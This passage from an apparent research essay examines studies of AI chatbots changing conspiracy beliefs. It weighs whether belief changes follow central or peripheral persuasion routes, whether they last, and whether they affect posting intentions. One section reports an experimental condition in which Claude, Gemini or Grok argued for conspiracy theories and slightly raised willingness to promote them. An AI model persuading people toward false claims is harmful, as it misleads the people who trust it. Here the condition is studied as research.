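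In the fourth experiment, people who had heard arguments against a theory also received a correction of any false claims, and their belief in the theory stayed lower afterwards. This doesn't show that their new view was more resistant to change, because learning that a few arguments against a theory were wrong gives a person little reason to believe it.

Researchers could test whether the route affects resistance by persuading one group with good evidence and another with an impressive source until both groups' beliefs had changed equally. Weeks later, they could give both groups new counterarguments without discrediting the original evidence or source. The delay matters because the participants in the 2026 study had held their new beliefs for only a few minutes. After two months, a person may have forgotten which claims persuaded her, and rebutting those claims may have less effect.

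### Whether people act on their new beliefs

In the second of their 2024 studies, Costello and colleagues found that people who had discussed their conspiracy theory with the AI said they were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted it, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their willingness to join a protest in support of the theory did not fall significantly, but few people had wanted to protest anyway. These were intentions reported after the conversation, so they don't show whether anyone later behaved differently.

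The fourth experiment in the 2026 study came closer to measuring behaviour. Costello and colleagues had 1,272 people write a mock social media post about their theory before and after talking to the AI, and say how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would probably post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would probably post against it rose by 22.2. When Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for the theory, the share who would probably post in its favour rose by only about 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

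It is unlikely that the arguments against the theories persuaded people by the central route and the arguments for them by the peripheral route. The model predicts that central-route changes guide behaviour better, so changes in belief should then have been more closely related to changes in posting when the AI argued against a theory. The correlations were similar, and the one for arguments against a theory was slightly lower (0.34, compared with 0.41 for arguments in favour).

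Arguments against a theory also made people less willing to promote it even when their belief in it had not fallen. The researchers suggest that people are cautious about sharing claims that might be false, partly because doing so can damage their reputation. Someone might think a theory is 60% likely to be true and still not want to be publicly associated with it. Her posts would then reflect her standards for posting more than how she formed her belief.

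### Why persistence does not identify the route

In 2024 Costello and colleagues reported that their effect lasted and that it also influenced other beliefs and intentions. They took this as a sign that people had "seriously considered and internalized" the AI's arguments by the central route. But they acknowledged that every conversation mixed rational argument with social cues, which made the psychological process hard to confirm.

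A lasting belief change is evidence of the central route only to the extent that peripheral changes are less likely to last than central ones. As an invented example, suppose 90% of central changes last two months but only 30% of peripheral ones do. If the two routes seemed equally likely beforehand, a change that lasts two months is 75% likely to be central. But if something else raises the share of peripheral changes that last to 75%, that probability falls to about 55%. Several things could help peripheral changes last.

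People can remember a conclusion without remembering the reasons for it. The tenant may still believe that her landlord broke the law after she has forgotten the rest of the answer, including whether it gave any reasons. Her belief may last simply because nobody challenges it.

Participants may also repeat earlier answers because they want to appear consistent. In the conspiracy study, they rated the same sentence each time, so some may have remembered their last rating and given it again. A comparison group doesn't solve this problem, because its members would be repeating their original, higher ratings. The difference between the groups would persist even if nobody had thought about the theory since.

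In two months, people can also ask another chatbot, search for more information or talk to friends. If a conversation makes someone curious enough to do this, her new belief may last because of what she finds later. She may weigh that information carefully, even if a cue produced the original change.

The effect on other conspiracy beliefs is also ambiguous. A person who has thought hard about the evidence on one theory may notice the same flaws in others, or may adopt a rule such as "these theories usually turn out to be false" and apply it without examining them. People who trusted generative AI more also changed their beliefs more. They may have treated the AI as an authority, or they may have accepted its facts more readily and then weighed them.

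Changing the content of a conversation, as *Just the facts* did by removing facts, gives better evidence about the route. The 2024 experiments also allowed a small natural comparison, because about 1.2% of participants (around 25 people) named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall significantly, and the effect on them differed significantly from the effect on everyone else. This suggests that people don't simply accept any argument the AI gives them, but the group was small, and the AI's arguments may have been less forceful when it had information supporting the conspiracy.

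No study appears to have tracked the separate effects of detail and tone over time. Wu and colleagues varied both but measured beliefs only immediately after, while the follow-ups with conspiracy believers and voters measured how much of the effect of whole conversations remained. It is therefore unknown whether the extra belief change from detail would outlast the extra change from plain wording.

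The effects of detail and confidence could easily change differently over time. Details give a reader more supporting reasons to remember, but she may soon forget exact figures such as 66 votes to 32. She may also remember that an AI gave Rio as the answer but forget that it wrote "might be". A hedged answer could then become more persuasive as she forgets the hedge, and the advantage of unhedged wording would shrink.

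Researchers could test this by adding a follow-up a few weeks after an experiment like Wu and colleagues' and asking only half of the participants for a rating immediately after the answer. The other half would have no new rating to repeat, so a difference between the halves at the follow-up would show how much the first rating had helped to preserve the change.
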